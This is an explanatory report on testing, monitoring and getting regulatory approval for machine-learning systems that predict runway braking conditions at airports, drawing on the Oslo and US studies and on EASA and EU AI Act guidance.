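Pilots may not understand probabilities as well as they think. Knecht (2019), in *Exploring General Aviation Pilots' Response to Graphical Presentation of Probabilistic Weather*, argues against expecting them to learn probability displays quickly, because most have no training in probability. Pilots also cannot tell from a single flight whether a probability was right. A forecast that gave a 20% chance of a storm may still have been good even if the pilot meets one.

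Knecht's second concern is the size of the coloured area on the map. The display combines several weather models and shows how many of them predict heavy weather in each place. The coloured area is therefore at least as large as the storm in any single model, and earlier research suggested that pilots may react more strongly just because it looks bigger. A runway display could have a similar effect if a crew saw a range reaching down to "poor" and ignored the much more likely "medium".

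Knecht tested three displays on 18 general aviation pilots, using nine weather scenarios. One showed only past weather, another added a single forecast and the third added probabilities. The pilots preferred both forecast displays to past weather alone and thought they would be safer with them. They rated the probabilities slightly higher than the single forecast, but the difference was not statistically significant, and pilots disagreed widely. They did not find the probabilities more tiring to use. This answers part of the objection, but pilots' opinions about a display do not show whether they would fly more safely with it.

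Uncertainty may also make people put off a decision. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes an experiment by Tversky and Shafir in which students considered booking a holiday. Those who did not know whether they had passed an exam were much less likely to book than those who knew, and were willing to pay a small sum to decide later. A delay can be useful to airport staff if they spend it inspecting the runway, but it can be dangerous for a crew on final approach, because an aircraft at 140 knots covers about 720 metres in ten seconds.

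The best counterevidence is McGuirl and Sarter's experiment, in which pilots had very little time to recover from an icing stall but did better with changing confidence information than without it. However, they were instructors who practised with the display over 28 approaches, and the information helped them with a choice they could quickly reverse. A crew can't reverse a landing once the aircraft has slowed down too much to take off again, so the time to consider the uncertainty is before the descent, when the crew can still choose another runway or airport.

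## Testing the combined system and getting it approved

Before staff or pilots rely on such a display, the airport has to test the whole system: both models, the step that turns their results into a code or an action, and the people who decide. It also has to find out which approval rules apply.

### Why separate scores are not enough

The published Oslo scores describe each model by itself. They do not show how often both models are wrong about the same landing.

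Suppose 100 aircraft land on runways with poor braking. The classification model misses ten of them, and the regression model predicts good braking for ten. If the errors are independent, both models will be wrong about one landing on average. If both models fail in the same unusual weather, they will be wrong about the same ten, and staff will get no warning for ten landings instead of one. Each model's score is the same in both cases. Some overlap is likely at Oslo because both models use the same 151 inputs.

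Converting the predicted friction coefficient into a code can also add errors. Midtfjord and colleagues note that the international braking scale was gaining an extra grade, and that their trained models would need only new limits between the grades. New limits don't change the error in the friction coefficient, but they can change the codes that pilots receive, so the airport would have to test those codes again.

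### Scoring the final code

An end-to-end test replays past winters as if they were happening now:

1. The system receives only the weather readings and runway reports that staff had at that moment.
2. It produces a code or a recommended action, with any delay it would have in real use.
3. The testers compare the result with the braking that the next aircraft achieved.
4. They weight each error by its likely consequences and add up the total.

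Travnik and Hansman come closer to this than the Oslo researchers because they judge the final code. They point out that giving a 6 to a landing that should have a 0 is worse than giving it a 1.

The table compares two invented systems on 1,000 landings. Both give the right code 950 times.

| Error | Cost of each | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 3, should be 5 | 2 | 40 | 30 |
| Gives 1, should be 3 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
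| Gives 5, should be 3 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Gives 3, should be 1 | 50 | 0 | 10 |
| Total cost | | 130 | 760 |

System B's total penalty is almost six times as high because 20 of its errors make the runway look safer than it is. A more detailed test would replace the fixed penalties with a landing-distance calculation for each aircraft. In the earlier Boeing 737-700 example, reporting a 3 instead of a 1 leads to an overrun on a 7,000-foot runway but not on a 9,000-foot one.

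Ordinary landings give only a lower limit for the friction, so they can show that a code was too low but not that it was too high. Only friction-limited landings, which are rare, can provide evidence that a code was dangerously high.

An airport would need 299 independent landings with poor braking, none of them given a dangerously high code, to show with 95% confidence that the system makes this error in fewer than 1% of such landings.

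### Testing with the staff

Staff can correct a wrong prediction, but they can also follow it into a mistake, as happened in the simulator studies. An airport can measure both effects by having supervisors and inspectors work through replayed storms, some with the system and some without it, in random order. The airport scores the code they would publish or the action they would order, and times each decision.

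The replays should include many cases that the system got wrong, since otherwise staff would see too few of them to learn anything. The testers then have to weight the results by how often such errors occur in real use. Suppose staff working alone publish a dangerously high code in 6% of cases. With the system, they do so in 3% of cases when it is right and 30% when it is wrong. If half of the replays contain a system error, the raw rate is 16.5%, well above the 6% without the system. If the system is right 95% of the time in real use, the weighted rate is 4.4%, which is better than without it. If it is right only 85% of the time, the rate is 7.1%, which is slightly worse.

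### Leakage between landings

A test is too easy if its cases are almost the same as cases in the training data. Runway data are prone to this problem, called leakage. The Oslo data contain about 20,000 landings per winter, or roughly 110 a day if a winter season lasts 180 days. Two aircraft that land ten minutes apart have nearly the same weather history and often the same runway report.

Midtfjord and colleagues divided their data into ten parts, or folds, and tested their models on each fold after training on the other nine. Within each set of nine, they split the data three ways to choose settings such as the number of trees. This nested procedure avoids tuning a model on its own test data, but it does not prevent similar landings from appearing in both the training and test data. The researchers do not say whether they kept landings from the same storm or winter in the same fold.

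If landings were assigned at random, any other landing from the same storm as a test landing had about a 90% chance of being in the training data. With two such landings, the chance that at least one was in the training data is about 99%. A model with up to 250 trees could learn to recognize a particular storm, for example by its air pressure over the previous 24 hours, and repeat the outcome of the neighbouring landings. That would raise its test score without improving its predictions for new storms.

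The area under the curve varied little between the ten folds, with a standard deviation of 0.005. This is reassuring only if the folds contained different winters. If the folds were random, each would contain a mixture of all ten winters, so the scores would be similar even if the model did badly in a winter it had not been trained on.

Travnik and Hansman used 60% of their landings for training, 30% for tuning and setting thresholds, and 10% for testing, and they don't describe grouping landings by storm either. Their model for code 0 reached an area under the curve of about 0.97, but the training data had only 122 code 0 landings, so the test data probably had about 20, possibly from even fewer storms. Their test on past excursions shared no storms with the training data, because those landings took place years earlier.

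Similar landings also make a test seem more precise than it is. If *N* landings come in groups of *m* with a correlation of *ρ* within each group, they carry about as much information as

*N*/[1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

independent landings. Suppose a test has 1,000 slippery landings from 50 storms, 20 in each, with a correlation of 0.3. They are worth about 149 independent ones. The 95% margin of error around a sensitivity of 92% is then about 4.4 percentage points instead of 1.7.

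### Tests by winter and by airport

The simplest remedy is to train the Oslo models on nine winters and test them on the tenth, repeating this for each winter. A stricter version trains only on winters before the test winter, because a model in service has no future data. This version would also show whether changes in runway treatment make old data less useful. If the data are split by storm instead, training and test landings should be at least 24 hours apart, because the models use weather readings from the previous day.

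Midtfjord and colleagues have published their code and trained models. If Avinor supplied the data, other researchers could test these models on the winters since 2018/19, because data from those winters cannot have leaked into the training.

Moving the model to another airport is harder. One input is which of Oslo's two runways the aircraft uses, and that has no meaning elsewhere. Pilots also brake harder on shorter runways, so more landings become friction-limited. If slippery landings are twice as common at the new airport and nothing else differs, a prediction of 10% from the Oslo model should be about 19%.

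The Oslo researchers planned to try both their finished model and newly trained ones at other airports, then combine the two approaches through transfer learning, which adapts an existing model with local data. A useful test would start with no local landings and add one winter at a time, to show how much data a new airport needs. The American cascade could be tested similarly by training it without some airports and then testing it on them. Its apparent failure at high-altitude Quito suggests that it could perform much worse at unusual airports.

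The data also cover few aircraft types. The Oslo data contain only Boeing 737s, and the American data contain 737s (88%) and Airbus A319s, A320s and A321s. Travnik and Hansman say their model applies only to these types, but an airport publishes the same code for every aircraft. Midtfjord and colleagues argue that the friction coefficient applies to any type, but they accept that wind may have a different effect on whether a landing becomes friction-limited for larger or heavier aircraft. Their classification model may therefore transfer less well to other aircraft than their regression model does.

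### Silent running

After these tests, the airport can run the system live without showing staff the results. This reveals problems that don't appear in clean historical data, such as late sensor readings and typing errors in runway reports. Nobody acts on the warnings, so the system does not change the outcomes used to judge it. Travnik and Hansman similarly suggest running their model alongside the usual assessment to see whether the two agree.

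The model and the published code can agree and both be wrong. If the airport sends an inspector only when they differ, it will never find these cases, so it should also do some inspections at random times.

One winter is probably too short to test the system. Oslo averaged about 516 slippery landings per winter, but these may come from a small number of storms, and a mild winter could have very few such landings.

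### Monitoring in service

A test result applies only as long as the conditions stay similar, and several things can change:

- **Sensors:** The Oslo models can handle a missing reading. A temperature sensor stuck at −3 °C is more dangerous because the value looks plausible. The airport can compare sensors with each other and flag readings that stop changing. It can also freeze each input in old data to see which faults would change the final code.
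- **Chemicals:** The models know whether crews have used chemicals but not which product. If the airport switches to a new one, the input stays the same while its effect on the runway may not. The airport should record the product and check the errors separately for each.
- **Climate:** Warmer winters could bring more rain on snow and more hours near 0 °C. By December 2026, seven complete winters had passed since the end of the Oslo training data. The airport can track how often the weather falls outside the range of those data, and whether errors grow when it does.

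Monitoring can raise false alarms too. Suppose the model's probabilities for January add up to 60 slippery landings, but 90 occur. If landings were independent, the standard deviation would be about 8, and an excess of 30 would almost certainly mean something was wrong. If slippery landings cluster in storms and this makes the variance five times as large, the standard deviation is about 17, and one bad storm could explain the difference. The airport should investigate, but not retrain the model on that evidence alone.

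### What regulators ask

European guidance covers much of this testing. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) proposes asking how an organization will detect declining performance, changes in the data and misuse after a system enters service. The paper also warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough".

The most detailed guidance is Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024. It is not binding, and its objectives depend on how much the system does. Level 1A systems help people gather or analyse information, and Level 1B systems support a decision. Level 2 systems make decisions or take actions under human oversight. A screen showing the probability and the braking grade would probably be Level 1A. Adding a recommendation such as "sweep now" would probably make it Level 1B, and publishing codes automatically could make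 it Level 2.

The difference matters because EASA considers existing design guidelines sufficient for Level 1A. From Level 1B, it adds objectives for explaining outputs and showing when they may be unreliable:

- Developers should present "explanations to the end user in a clear and unambiguous form".
- Users should be able to judge from the explanation whether a decision is appropriate.
- Developers should make sure that each explanation is valid.
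- The amount of detail should suit the user and the time available, with more on request.
- Training should teach users what to do when the system reports low confidence or conditions outside its operational design domain, the conditions for which its developers designed it.
- Users should receive "information concerning unsafe AI-based system operating conditions" in time to act on it.

Oslo's proposed screen gives reasons, but it would need changes to meet these objectives because it does not warn about unfamiliar weather or show how reliable the friction estimate is. It is less clear whether its reasons count as valid, since SHAP values accurately describe the model but may be misleading about the runway.

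The concept paper includes an example that does more, a camera system from the company Daedalean that guides pilots towards a runway and gives an uncertainty and a validity flag with every output. Once the system is in service, its developers could compare its outputs with satellite and radio navigation. A runway model can't be checked constantly in this way, because friction-limited landings are rare.

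EASA also wants records that let investigators reconstruct a system's inputs, outputs and interactions with users before an accident. A runway system would have to store the sensor readings, the prediction, what the screen showed and what staff then did.

### From guidance to rules

The EU's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, amends the basic EU aviation regulation through its Article 108. EASA is writing aviation rules that reflect the Act's requirements for high-risk AI. It published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA says the proposal's detailed specifications will first support the aviation areas named in Article 108 and could later extend to others. Unmanned Airspace reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the specifications to the rules for each area. EASA's September 2026 paper lists the first proposal, but not the second, among the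 agency's recent work.

EASA is still expanding its guidance and took comments until 12 August on a proposed Issue 03 (EASA, 2026). This issue adds advanced automation and further techniques, including symbolic AI, which works with logic and explicit knowledge. EASA already applies the earlier concept papers to individual certification projects through special conditions. The first approvals might be for systems that warn crews of a runway overrun, according to Dubois in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*.

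The standards organizations SAE and EUROCAE are preparing a joint standard for AI in aviation, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026) gives the end of 2026 as the planned publication date. EASA expects to use this work when it defines how developers can show they meet its objectives.

The US FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes AI that stays fixed after training from AI that keeps learning in use. The Oslo models are the fixed type, but each retraining would create a new version to test.

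### Whether an airport tool is covered

In *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, EASA plans to address airports in the last of four subtasks, after the areas named in Article 108. It does plan to amend the EU's airport regulation and the rules for safety-related airport equipment, but it is unclear whether ground-based software that only advises staff would count as such equipment.

The existing airport rules apply in the meantime. The 2024 concept paper finds that they do not prevent the use of Level 1 or Level 2 AI, and it lists the rule on assigning runway condition codes as relevant to AI. The airport operator therefore remains responsible for the code, whatever the model predicts. Norway also applies the EU's aviation safety rules, although it is not a member.

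How staff use the tool may decide how much approval it needs. EASA's 2026 paper suggests that a tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently checks its outputs. If an organization relies on unchecked outputs for a safety-related task, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. An airport that inspects the runway after every warning but skips inspections when the probability is low is checking only the warnings. It would need the strongest evidence for the low-probability predictions, because it relies on them without checking.
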